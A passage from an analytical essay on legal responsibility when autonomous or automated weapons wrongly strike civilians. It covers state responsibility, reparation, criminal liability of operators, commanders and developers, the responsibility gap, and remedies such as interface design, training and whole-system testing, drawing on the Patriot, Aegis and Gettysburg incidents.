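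Others argue that directing an attack at civilians implies intending to do so. Pacholska cites a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies that have ruled on state responsibility for violations of IHL. The commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found that the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the UK High Court described distinction as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians". Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent. Pacholska concludes that it is "defensible" to say that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate distinction.

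These precedents give only modest support. Shelling can damage houses without anyone mistaking them for military targets, so the Eritrean case was not clearly about mistaken identity. The commission also mentioned that the shelling could have been unlawful because it was indiscriminate. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision.

In 2020 the legal scholar Marko Milanovic proposed a test that makes the dispute less important. He would excuse a mistake only if it was both honest and reasonable (Hathaway and Khan, *“Mistakes” in War*, 2024). An honest but unreasonable mistake would always break the law, because the attacker must have failed to take some feasible precaution, such as checking the target.

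Milanovic illustrates the difference with two NATO attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999. An American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew, relying on an outdated map, believed they were attacking a Yugoslav military supply office. He considers this mistake honest but probably unreasonable, since there were many feasible ways to avoid it. In the other attack, a pilot aimed a guided bomb at a railway bridge without knowing a train was about to cross, and the bomb hit the train. The pilot saw that the bridge was still standing and fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. A committee advising the war crimes prosecutor recommended against an investigation, but its members disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless.

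Whether distinction requires intent matters mainly when a mistake is reasonable. On the objective view, which doesn't require intent, the state has still breached distinction, but if intent is required, it may have broken no rule. A state that makes an unreasonable mistake has broken the rule on precautions either way.

The same reasoning applies to air defence. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran blamed human error. Milanovic thought that the mistake was unreasonable even if honest, and that Iran had violated the victims' human rights. *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) concluded that Iran had most likely violated IHL. Hathaway and Khan disagreed because they saw no armed conflict to which IHL could apply. But none of these analyses treats the mistake as a sufficient excuse.

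### A malfunction nobody could foresee

Suppose the defensive system fires at the airliner because a component has failed in a way that no test or earlier incident suggested was possible. The commander could not have taken precautions against that failure, so the claim would have to rest on the rule of distinction. The claimant would have to persuade a tribunal that hitting a civilian aircraft breaches that rule regardless of intent.

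Even then, the state could plead force majeure, which excuses a breach when an event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to comply. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, but that a state may be responsible for a design flaw it overlooked. Under Article 23 of the International Law Commission's text, a state also cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or it had assumed the risk. A state that fields a weapon knowing that its behaviour is hard to predict has arguably assumed the risk that it will behave unexpectedly.

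Bo and colleagues quote the United States as saying that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those that result from a malfunction. These positions may be closer than they seem, because Switzerland refers to "unlawful" acts and so leaves open whether every harmful malfunction is unlawful.

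### A known fault

The state's position is much weaker if tests have already shown that the computer mistakes descending airliners for missiles. Using the system unchanged beside a civil air route could breach the duty to take feasible precautions and, if errors are likely enough, the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The claimant would have to show that the army knew or should have known about the fault, that the fault contributed to the launch, and that the army could feasibly have reduced the risk, for example by switching to a mode that requires approval for each shot.

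The people using a weapon may not know about a fault that others have found. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, did not learn in training what tests had shown about the software's errors. A commander without that information may act reasonably even if the state as a whole does not. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective, so it can cover failures spread across many people, but they warn that it may be hard to identify where in the chain someone failed in a duty. Proving a specific omission, such as not passing on the test results, would probably be easier than adding up what different officials knew.

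An army can also learn about a fault from its own earlier mistakes. Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. In a 2015 strike in Ramadi, an apparent heavy object being dragged into a building turned out to be a small person, probably a child. After a 2016 strike in Manbij, analysts concluded that objects carried by two fleeing men may have been a child and an infant. One such mistake may be reasonable, but an army that has recorded several has reason to expect more.

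### An operator misled by the display

Suppose the system needs approval for each launch, the screen shows a convincing missile track, and the operator approves. Whether this is a breach depends mainly on whether she and her commander did everything feasible to verify the target. The claimant would have to identify a further check that a reasonable person would have made in the time available.

Pacholska examines a similar mistake in a hypothetical attack on villagers fleeing from fighters at night. The villagers carry machetes for protection and approach a military base whose automatic guns are programmed to detect armed intruders. They ignore warnings, sentries wrongly confirm that they are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. Pacholska finds no breach if no other precaution was feasible, and considers it irrelevant whether the wrong information came from a computer or a sentry.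 In another version, the guns fire without human approval. Pacholska concludes that the state has then violated the rules on both precautions and distinction, because it did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

The results differ because sentries were available to look at the villagers. A launch without a human check may not be a breach when a missile is approaching and there is no time for one. The finding of no breach depends heavily on assuming that nothing else was feasible. A commander who knew that fighters had just attacked a nearby village had reason to expect refugees.

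An operator's mistake can be reasonable even if the army acted unreasonably in giving her misleading information. *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026) argues that if a targeting system had received outdated data about the school, the failure to keep that data current would itself violate the duty to take feasible precautions. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) points out that, under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, mistakes and accidents do not by themselves violate that duty. These positions are compatible if the violation is neglecting the data and not merely hitting the wrong building.

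### A foreseeable failure to intervene

The operator's halt command arrives at second 32 even though every component worked and she read the screen correctly. The commander's decision to rely on her veto may still have breached the ban on indiscriminate attacks or the duty to take feasible precautions.

The claimant would need evidence from tests or exercises of how long operators take, or evidence that the army neglected to find out. The claimant would also have to show that the commander relied on the operator's veto to protect civil aircraft and that a better arrangement was feasible, such as letting the operator halt the launch before consulting anyone. Even if nobody breached the duty to cancel the attack, the state could be responsible for the decision to activate the system.

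Autonomous cyber tools pose a similar problem, because their code can keep spreading after users lose control of it. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomy raises no fundamentally new legal issues in this area but makes violations more likely, because the tools may have unintended effects. Some lawyers therefore focus on due diligence, which, like the duty of constant care, requires effort rather than a particular result.

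Stuxnet, the malware that reached Iran's Natanz nuclear facility in 2009, is an example of such effort. Its makers limited its effects before releasing it by having it activate only on computers with a particular Siemens program and by including a self-destruct mechanism. An army that expects an operator's veto to fail may likewise have to limit the weapon in advance. The claimant would then need to show only that the army neglected a risk it should have managed, not that anyone foresaw the destruction of this particular airliner.

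### What the state owes afterwards

A state cannot know whether a strike was a blameless accident until somebody investigates it. Hathaway and Khan explain that states must investigate possible violations by their forces and act on what they find, but they also document how weak these investigations can be. Of the reports Hathaway and Khan studied, the US military judged only about 200 credible. It sometimes let units investigate themselves, relied on inadequate video or kept incomplete strike logs. After a 2015 strike killed four civilians in Mosul, investigators had no video to review because of an equipment error.

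Investigators of a failed handoff need to know what the operator's screen showed and when she pressed the key. Bo and colleagues think that digital logs could make autonomous weapons easier to investigate, but that opaque software could make it harder to establish why a weapon fired. The state that used the weapon will usually hold this evidence, which puts a foreign claimant at a disadvantage.

If the strike was a breach, the state must stop any ongoing wrongful conduct, which may require recalling or disabling other weapons with the same fault that are still searching for targets. Where circumstances require, the state must also offer assurances that it will not repeat the breach. It must make full reparation, which includes restoring what the victims lost where possible, paying compensation, acknowledging the wrong and expressing regret.

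If there was no breach, the state owes no reparation under these rules. But its duty to take care continues, and it now knows more about the weapon. If it uses the same system unchanged the following night, a second launch at an airliner could be a breach even if the first was not.

Civilians often receive no compensation even when the state acted unlawfully, according to Hathaway and Squires (2026) in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation in the law of war "depersonalized" because the injured person is not the claimant. Some states make *ex gratia* payments, which do not admit legal responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting liability, to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Flight 655. The settlement ended Iran's case at the International Court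 of Justice, so the court never decided whether the shootdown was a breach.

### Should states pay without a breach?

In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause serious violations of IHL without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In such cases no person should face criminal punishment, but Crootof wants the state to pay, on the model of tort law, under which people can owe damages for harm that is not a crime. A second article called *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts in war, for which nobody is currently liable. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) argues that one-off bodies, such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, help particular groups of victims but have limited reach.

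International law already imposes liability without fault elsewhere. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, the victims of an airliner shootdown would not have to prove what the army knew about its veto.

It could also give armies a reason to prevent accidents that a tribunal might excuse. In the earlier example of 100 nights of air defence, requiring approval for each shot during the busiest hours cut the nightly chance of a wrongful launch from 1% to 0.1%. That lowers the expected number of wrongful launches from one to 0.1. If each cost the state $400 million in compensation, its expected bill would fall from $400 million to $40 million. Under present law, the state would owe nothing under either arrangement if it persuaded a tribunal that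 both were reasonable.

The main objection to liability without fault is that making armies pay for lawful harm would upset the compromise that lets them cause some civilian harm if they follow the rules. Ronen, in *Avoid or Compensate?*, considers this disruption likely and adds that such a rule might not affect all parties equally and would be difficult to enforce. A rich state could treat compensation as a cost of fighting, while a poor state defending its own cities might be unable to pay. States that expect to fight often would also have little reason to accept the rule.

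Limiting the rule to autonomous weapons would disturb the compromise less. But if a state had to pay for accidents with an autonomous weapon and not for the same harm from an ordinary bomb, it might choose the bomb even where the autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians.

Pacholska suggests a narrower change for future weapons that can alter their own rules of operation. The state would answer for such a weapon's conduct as it does for a soldier's, so responsibility would no longer depend on finding fault with a commander who had used a properly tested weapon. This would solve the problem of attribution, but if the principle of distinction prohibits only intentional attacks, a tribunal would still have to decide whose intention counts when a machine has chosen the target.

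## Who can be held criminally responsible?

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an armed drone to search a road for enemy armoured vehicles. When the drone's computer finds one, the operator sees an image and has eight seconds to veto the strike. The computer labels a civilian bus as a troop carrier, the operator does not veto the strike, and 12 passengers die. The commander had read army test results showing that operators stop only four in ten mistaken strikes.

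The state may have to pay compensation for the bus, but a court can imprison only people. To convict someone, a prosecutor has to prove not only a breach of IHL but also that the person committed or took part in a war crime, with the state of mind that the crime requires.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Attacking civilians is a war crime under Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). People act with intent if they want to hit civilians, and with knowledge if they are practically certain they will. They are reckless if they see a serious risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a careful person would have seen. Many European legal systems also recognise *dolus eventualis*, which is similar to recklessness and applies when a person foresees the harm and accepts it.

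Article 85 of the protocol covers attacks on civilians that are made "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. Bo and colleagues explain that the ICRC's commentary takes "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and that the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reads the tribunal's Galić judgment as requiring intent for the act of attacking, but only recklessness as to whether the people attacked were civilians.

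The Rome Statute is stricter. Under Article 30, a person must normally mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The article does not mention recklessness, and many scholars conclude that recklessness is not enough. Whether *dolus eventualis* is enough for unlawful attacks remains disputed, although *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) cites the ICC's 2012 judgment against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga as ruling it out.

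The Rome Statute's crime is broader than the protocol's in one respect, because it does not require anyone to be hurt. If the drone had missed the bus, only the Statute's crime could apply, and only if the attacker had the necessary intent.

### The operator

The operator is hard to prosecute because she did nothing. Gaeta argues that whoever uses an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even if software picks the target. Here that person is the commander who sent the drone. To convict the operator, a court would have to treat her failure to veto as equivalent to an attack.

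A person who fails to prevent a harm they had a duty to prevent can be guilty of causing it, which criminal lawyers call commission by omission. In many countries, for example, a lifeguard who deliberately lets a child drown can be guilty of homicide, because the lifeguard had a duty to help and was able to. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) applies this idea to an operator who fails to stop a strike on a bus. Most national legal systems accept commission by omission, and Article 86 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. The position at the International Criminal Court is less certain, because the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general provision on omissions and scholars disagree about what the deletion means.

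The operator's duty would come from the rule that an attack must be cancelled if it turns out to be unlawful. Bo thinks this rule is a plausible basis for her responsibility, although someone could object that she was only monitoring the attack, not carrying it out. Neglecting precautions is not a war crime in itself, so a prosecutor would have to link her inaction to the crime of attacking civilians.

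She must also have been able to stop the strike. Suppose that pressing the veto key and sending the command takes two seconds.

| What happened in the eight seconds | Protocol I and the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| She recognised the bus at second 3 and wanted it hit | Probably a war crime | A war crime if the court accepts omissions |
| At second 3 she thought it might well be a bus, but took the chance | Possibly a war crime, through recklessness | Probably not |
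| She noticed nothing wrong | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| She recognised the bus at second 7 and pressed the key, but the command arrived at second 9 | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

Most failed handoffs probably resemble the last two rows. Coco points out in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that automation bias can keep operators from recognising a machine's errors. A person who does not see a risk cannot consciously take it. According to the Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo had similarly concluded in an earlier article that even *dolus eventualis* might be impossible to establish in most cases where people and machines choose targets together.

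Holbrook and colleagues found, however, that people who defer to a machine sometimes still have doubts. An operator who defers while unsure knows she may be about to let civilians die. Her defence would be that the risk was justified, because the army had trained her to trust the system and a real troop carrier might have escaped.

If she was merely careless, national law may still apply. Bo and colleagues note that some states criminalise certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary or administrative matter.

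### The commander who ordered activation

The commander's conduct is easier to establish, because sending the drone was an act of attack. In Gaeta's view, the strike on the bus was part of that attack even though a system fault caused it, just as a missile that veers off course is still part of the attack of whoever fired it. The case against the commander therefore depends on what he knew and intended.

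Suppose the commander's staff estimate that the drone will select a civilian vehicle on 25% of its missions along this road. The veto stops 40% of those strikes, so there is a 15% chance that a mission will hit a civilian vehicle. The commander knows these figures and sends the drone anyway.

Under the protocol, as the Yugoslavia tribunal interpreted it, he may be guilty because he foresaw a substantial risk to civilians and accepted it. The court would then ask whether anything justified the risk. Under Article 30, he has a strong defence. The drone hits no civilian vehicle on 85% of missions, so he was not aware that it would hit one in the ordinary course of events. On the same facts, a national court that applies the protocol's standard could convict him and the ICC could acquit him.

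The answer is less clear if the commander orders 30 such missions at once. With the weak veto, the chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle is about 99%, assuming the missions are independent, compared with about 53% if the veto stopped nine mistaken strikes in ten. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew his order would lead to a civilian vehicle being hit. The defence would reply that the charge concerns one attack on one bus, and that this attack was never certain to happen. Article 30 does not specify how many missions a court should consider together.

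*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a similar case. A general under pressure for results uses an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school. Coco reports an argument that knowledge can exist where a system trained in one environment predictably fails in another. If a drone had learned to recognise vehicles only in open desert, and tests in towns had almost always gone wrong, the commander could hardly claim that he expected it to work in a town.

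Knowledge is harder to prove when a weapon is unpredictable. Greipl (2023), in *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*, shows that this can be a problem even when someone deliberately uses a learning system to commit a crime, because the user may not be certain what it will do. A test based on recklessness works better for such weapons, since a commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable already knows of a risk.

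Prosecutors might instead charge the commander with an indiscriminate attack, but neither treaty defines a separate war crime of failing to distinguish between civilian and military targets. Bo notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal, and later the ICC in its case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, which brings back the question of intent. Launching an attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm is a separate crime, but that crime addresses disproportionate attacks, not mistaken identity.

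A commander who never read the test report would be harder to convict than one who did, because he would at most be negligent. Ignorance is a weaker defence for superiors accused of failing to control their subordinates.

### The superior who failed to prevent the crime

Under command responsibility, superiors can be held criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The prosecutor must prove that the superior had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and did not take necessary and reasonable measures. Article 28 of the Rome Statute also requires that the crimes resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

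Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish the crimes, so rank alone does not prove it. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that courts require different levels of knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether superiors "had reason to know", meaning they had information that should have alerted them. For military commanders, the Rome Statute uses "should have known", which pre-trial judges interpreted as a duty to seek information. Under that interpretation, negligence is enough to make a commander liable.

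Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Suppose the drone commander's superior, a brigade commander, learns that the drone hit two civilian cars last week because operators vetoed too late. She has the power to ground it but lets the missions continue. If the operator noticed nothing and the drone commander lacked the intent that the ICC requires, no subordinate committed a crime that she could have prevented. She is then not liable under this doctrine, however serious her negligence was.

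Some lawyers would solve this by treating the weapon itself as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that autonomous cyber weapons operate within a system of command much as soldiers do, because commanders can instruct, monitor, replace and withdraw them. Commanders cannot punish software, but the Rome Statute also refers to repressing crimes, which could mean correcting the fault or taking the weapon out of use. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) likewise argues that courts should recognise "digital subordinates", including the software that recommends targets for people to approve.

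Opponents reply that a subordinate must commit a crime, which requires a mind capable of intent or knowledge. Coco regards AI as a tool, incapable of the mental states that criminal law requires. The ICC has jurisdiction only over human beings, and Bo and colleagues add that states in the United Nations talks have agreed not to treat autonomous weapons as people.

The objections are more convincing under present law. If the drone were a subordinate, its commander could be guilty for negligently failing to control it, but he would need intent or knowledge to be guilty of an attack he launched himself. Calling the weapon a subordinate would therefore lower the mental state that prosecutors must prove for the same crime. States could choose to punish negligence, but it would be more honest to do so openly than by relabeling the weapon.

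The theory might also fail in the cases it is meant to solve. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander may lack effective control over a weapon that acts too fast or cannot communicate. They answer that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon without being able to control it and predict what it would do. That is a sensible standard of care, but under it the commander is at fault for deciding to use the weapon, and that fault can be established without regarding the weapon as a soldier.

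### Developers and procurement officials

Suppose an engineer set the drone's veto period at eight seconds, knowing that operators usually need 15 seconds to identify a vehicle, and the official who bought the drone also knew this but left it out of the manual. The engineer and the official may have done more to cause the deaths than the operator did, but they are the hardest to convict of a war crime.

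The most likely charge against an engineer or a procurement official is aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit the crime. Their help must have had a substantial effect, and they must have known that it would assist a war crime. The Rome Statute also requires that they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who wanted a fast weapon and an official who wanted to finish a purchase on time did not have that purpose. A charge against either of them also requires that someone committed the main crime. If the commander relied on the misleading manual and reasonably expected the veto to work, he probably did not commit one.

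Programmers are also harder to prosecute because a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that they usually do their work in peacetime. An engineer who updates the software during a war is easier to link to the conflict, but investigators may still have to work out which of many programmers, data labellers and managers caused the mistake.

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating developers and procurement officials as commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias would allow this only in exceptional cases, for example if a programmer makes the final programming decisions and effectively shares control of an operation. They exclude manufacturers, most programmers and the people who authorise weapons for military use. Their narrower view fits the doctrine better, because an official who signed a contract three years ago normally has no power to stop a strike or punish anyone for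 it. Such people might still be liable under national law, for example if they concealed test results.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. A machine that learns from its surroundings will make mistakes that neither its makers nor its users can foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either group. Society then has to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause. In the debate on weapons, the term usually refers to unlawful killings for which no one can be convicted of a war crime.

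If Gaeta is right, the gap in criminal responsibility is narrower than it appears, because a human always carries out the attack and the only question is whether that person had a guilty mind.

*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes another objection, in which the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a comparison with human mistakes. Soldiers who kill civilians through an honest mistake also lack intent, so they are not convicted of war crimes either. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, a mistake that Scharf and Bazzy attribute to overreliance on data. People chose the target, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If accidents of war already go unpunished, the lack of punishment alone is an odd reason to object to autonomous weapons.

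Autonomous weapons could widen this gap, although this comparison shows that they did not create it. Bo gives several reasons to expect it to widen. More of the people involved in attacks will be supervisors, whose failures are omissions. The weapons may misidentify targets more often in some situations, and their speed and opaque software may lead operators to take risks. Bo and colleagues add that someone who wants to kill civilians could hide that intent by blaming the machine's decision.

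The reason nobody is convicted also matters. If the drone hit the bus because of a fault that no test could have revealed, it may be that nobody deserves prison, and victims need an investigation and compensation more than a trial. But if the commander knew how often the veto failed and did not care, he was culpable. The ICC might still acquit him because states chose generally not to let it convict people for recklessness, and the same would be true if he had knowingly fired an unreliable rocket. National laws that punish reckless attacks could close much of this gap without treating machines as soldiers.

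Bo would also change the weapons to ensure human control. *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) argues that users can be blamed for failing to stop an attack only if they could supervise and stop it, at least in some foreseeable situations. It warns that unlawful attacks would otherwise go unpunished, and therefore calls for a treaty duty to ensure this control. The argument is strongest for operators, because a commander may be guilty of launching an attack that nobody can stop.

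### Blaming the nearest person

When few people could be held responsible, the wrong person can also end up being blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447, where people focused on the operators' errors even though confusing controls and automation had helped cause them.

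A 2019 Tesla crash near Los Angeles is a harder case. Gaeta describes how the car, running on Autopilot, went through a red light at high speed and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver, apparently without considering the use of Autopilot relevant, because Tesla sold it as driver assistance and drivers had to stay alert. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles after US regulators found that crashes might be more likely if drivers using its automated steering did not remain responsible for the car. The design may therefore have contributed to such crashes, but that does not make the driver innocent, since a person watching the road could have braked.

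If the drone operator needed 15 seconds to act and had eight, she was less able to act than that driver. The criminal law, applied carefully, should protect her, because the prosecutor must prove that she could have acted and had a guilty mind. Disciplinary proceedings may offer less protection. After the 2003 Patriot shootdown, for instance, an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who failed to stop missiles already in flight.

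She is also easy to blame. The drone's log may show that she had a veto and did not use it, while the decisions to allow eight seconds, ignore the test results and send the drone down a civilian road were made by several offices over several years. Bo's proposed duty of human control could make this worse if armies met it with a veto that rarely works, because there would then always be an operator to blame. To judge her fairly, a court would need to know how long people take to recognise a bus on that screen and who decided that eight seconds was enough.

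## What can design, training, testing and legal review achieve?

Before an army sends a drone down a civilian road, it can measure how long its operators take to recognise a bus on a screen. If they take too long, it can change the weapon, the training or the rules of use. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from accident investigations and from work on aviation and cars, and very little comes from controlled trials with weapon crews.

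### Limits that work without the operator

Limits on a weapon's area, duration and targets are useful because they do not depend on anyone's attention. In the earlier example of a weapon searching among military and civilian vehicles, removing the civilian vehicles from the area prevented more wrong strikes than even a good veto did. Limits on target type, however, depend on how accurately the target is described. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado aircraft met them.

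Targets also move. In a scenario published by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the only limit is the search area, the drones may hunt there for individual tanks that nobody has specifically chosen. The brigade therefore has to decide before launch what the drones should do if the formation is gone.

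Programming a weapon to abort when it loses its link prevents strikes that nobody can supervise. Armies give up this safeguard because, as the war in Ukraine shows, drones that can continue under jamming hit their targets far more often. One compromise lets the drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen and makes it abort in all other cases. But if a bus stops beside the target in the last few seconds, nobody can call off the strike. In air defence, aborting is also dangerous, because a battery that holds fire whenever it loses contact with headquarters may let a missile through.

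### Displays and workload

The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready status in April 2003 apparently did not realise that the batteries would then fire by themselves. A warning on his screen that the next ready launcher would fire might have stopped him. Other incidents also suggest that displays should be clearer. Kahn and colleagues trace a false missile alert in Hawaii to a poorly designed interface whose drop-down menus did not clearly distinguish the options. They also say the pilots of Air France Flight 447 received so many warnings at once that they struggled to work out what was wrong.

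A display could also show how certain the computer is, but this helps only if the figure is accurate, and neural networks can give high confidence to wrong answers. It may be more useful to show what the label is based on. The new watch on the USS Gettysburg did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty. If a fault warning had appeared beside the word "unknown", they would have known that a missing friendly signal meant little.

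More warnings do not necessarily make people pay attention. After Tesla's 2023 recall, a software update made Autopilot's alerts more prominent and suspended automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. Kahn and colleagues found that drivers could easily ignore the instructions and that the effectiveness of the changes was unclear. US regulators opened a new investigation four months after the recall.

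Giving each operator fewer weapons leaves more time for each decision, but no published trial shows how many weapons one person can safely supervise. Manufacturers are moving toward more weapons per operator. Anduril, an American company, advertises teams of its Altius drones under a single operator. According to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still approve each attack, so the drones can do more on their own than their users allow. That rule protects civilians only if the operator has time to examine each target. Even a light workload does not prevent every error, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only one urgent track to judge.

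### What the Army fixed after 2003

Training has been documented the longest, because Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His 1992 paper described the dangers of its automatic mode, but the Army ignored it. Hawley says a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". In 2017, Hawley described what had changed since.

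| Area | What the Army changed | What was still wrong in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | It accepted that the system is not always right | Units still lacked the constant wariness of the safest organisations |
| Decisions to fire | It added oversight before a launch | Crews in tests still made errors like those of 2003 |
| Content of training | It added cases like the 2003 shootdowns and taught crews to question the computer's labels | Most changes were additions to old courses |
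| Length of training | No substantial increase | Too short for such a complex job |
| Time in post | No adequate change | Crews moved on before they became truly proficient |

Before the war, the Army measured readiness by how well crews carried out set procedures. Its own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills". Hawley argues that such drills leave crews, like software, unable to cope with cases outside the script. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases until they learn when to trust the system and when to check it. But the extreme situations in which intervention matters most are also the hardest to simulate.

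Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem. He considers it largely unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, and no longer knows what training would be adequate for that job. He still supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, where operators who checked every step could be overwhelmed.

### Who should be able to halt an attack?

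The Air Force took over the authority to fire Patriot after the second shootdown and still held it in 2017. It has a wider view of where friendly aircraft are, but its permission may come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Armies can separate the authority to halt from the authority to fire. In the earlier example of a 30-second veto, letting the operator halt the launch without consulting anyone saved ten seconds, enough to make the veto work.

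This remedy also needs a reliable way to pass on the order. During the Gettysburg incident, others ignored calls for a ceasefire or did not hear them. Hawley names carrier flight decks among the places that stay safe in dangerous conditions. Even a junior sailor who sees a danger there can halt operations. An air-defence unit could adopt a similar rule, but it would have to train people to use the power well, because each mistaken halt might let a missile through.

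### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic functions. Both can label tracks, point out threats for a person to engage, or fire unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compared how the two services used these systems, to show that an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias.

Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and Army training rewarded quick reactions. The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified officers and sailors helped identify each track, even when Aegis was in an automatic mode, and a 1991 training manual warned that the IFF might be malfunctioning. Neither approach prevented disaster. In the Navy's case, the crew of the Vincennes misreported an altitude that Aegis had measured correctly.

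Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024, and its account of the Navy's record ends with the Vincennes. The following month, the Gettysburg fired at two American jets. Investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, a failing the comparison associates with the Army. The 1991 manual may help explain this. Its instructions were to seek help from aircraft if IFF got no reply, but if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". It is unclear whether the Navy still taught this in 2024, but the Gettysburg's crew reasoned in much the same way.

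The comparison still shows that two organisations can run similar equipment very differently. It does not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because there are too few shootdowns to rank the services. It also does not show that organisation matters more than equipment, since faulty equipment as well as poor training contributed to the shootdown by the Gettysburg.

### Testing the machine and the crew together

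Suppose engineers find that an air-defence computer mistakes one airliner in 1,000 for a missile, and that the hold key stops a launch within a tenth of a second. Even if both results are correct, the engineers can't tell from them how often an operator will press the key in time.

Testing the crew separately is not enough either. In a simulator with randomly chosen errors, operators might catch 90% of the mistaken labels. Testers who combine the two results would expect the system to fire at one airliner in 10,000. But the computer's real errors are not random, and they may involve aircraft that also look like missiles to the operator, who sees the same radar data. If operators catch only 40% of those errors, the system will fire at six airliners in 10,000. Testers therefore need to give crews the mistakes this computer actually makes.

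Two airliner crashes show the danger of assuming how people will respond to a malfunction. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. US investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it rated the danger of a malfunction.

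A test of the whole system would measure how many wrongful launches the crew stops, how long the crew takes to stop them, and how many correct launches it stops by mistake. Testers would repeat these measurements in bad conditions. The table gives invented results for a system that launches after 30 seconds, with 100 mislabelled airliners and 1,000 real missiles in each condition.

| Condition | Wrongful launches stopped | Median time to halt | Correct launches stopped by mistake |
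|---|---|---|---|
| Rested crew, working links | 90 of 100 | 16 s | 20 of 1,000 |
| Sixth hour of a night watch | 65 of 100 | 25 s | 40 of 1,000 |
| Jamming | 40 of 100 | 33 s | 60 of 1,000 |

The average across the three conditions is 65%, which would badly mislead a commander who expects jamming. With the separate results, the commander could shorten the night watch and keep the system out of automatic mode near civil air routes when jamming begins. The proportionality assessment would change too.

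Small tests cannot establish how reliably crews stop wrongful launches. If a crew stops nine out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If it stops 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 82–95%. Crews also expect errors during a test, so testers would have to let many uneventful hours pass between errors to reproduce a real watch. This makes a large, realistic test expensive.

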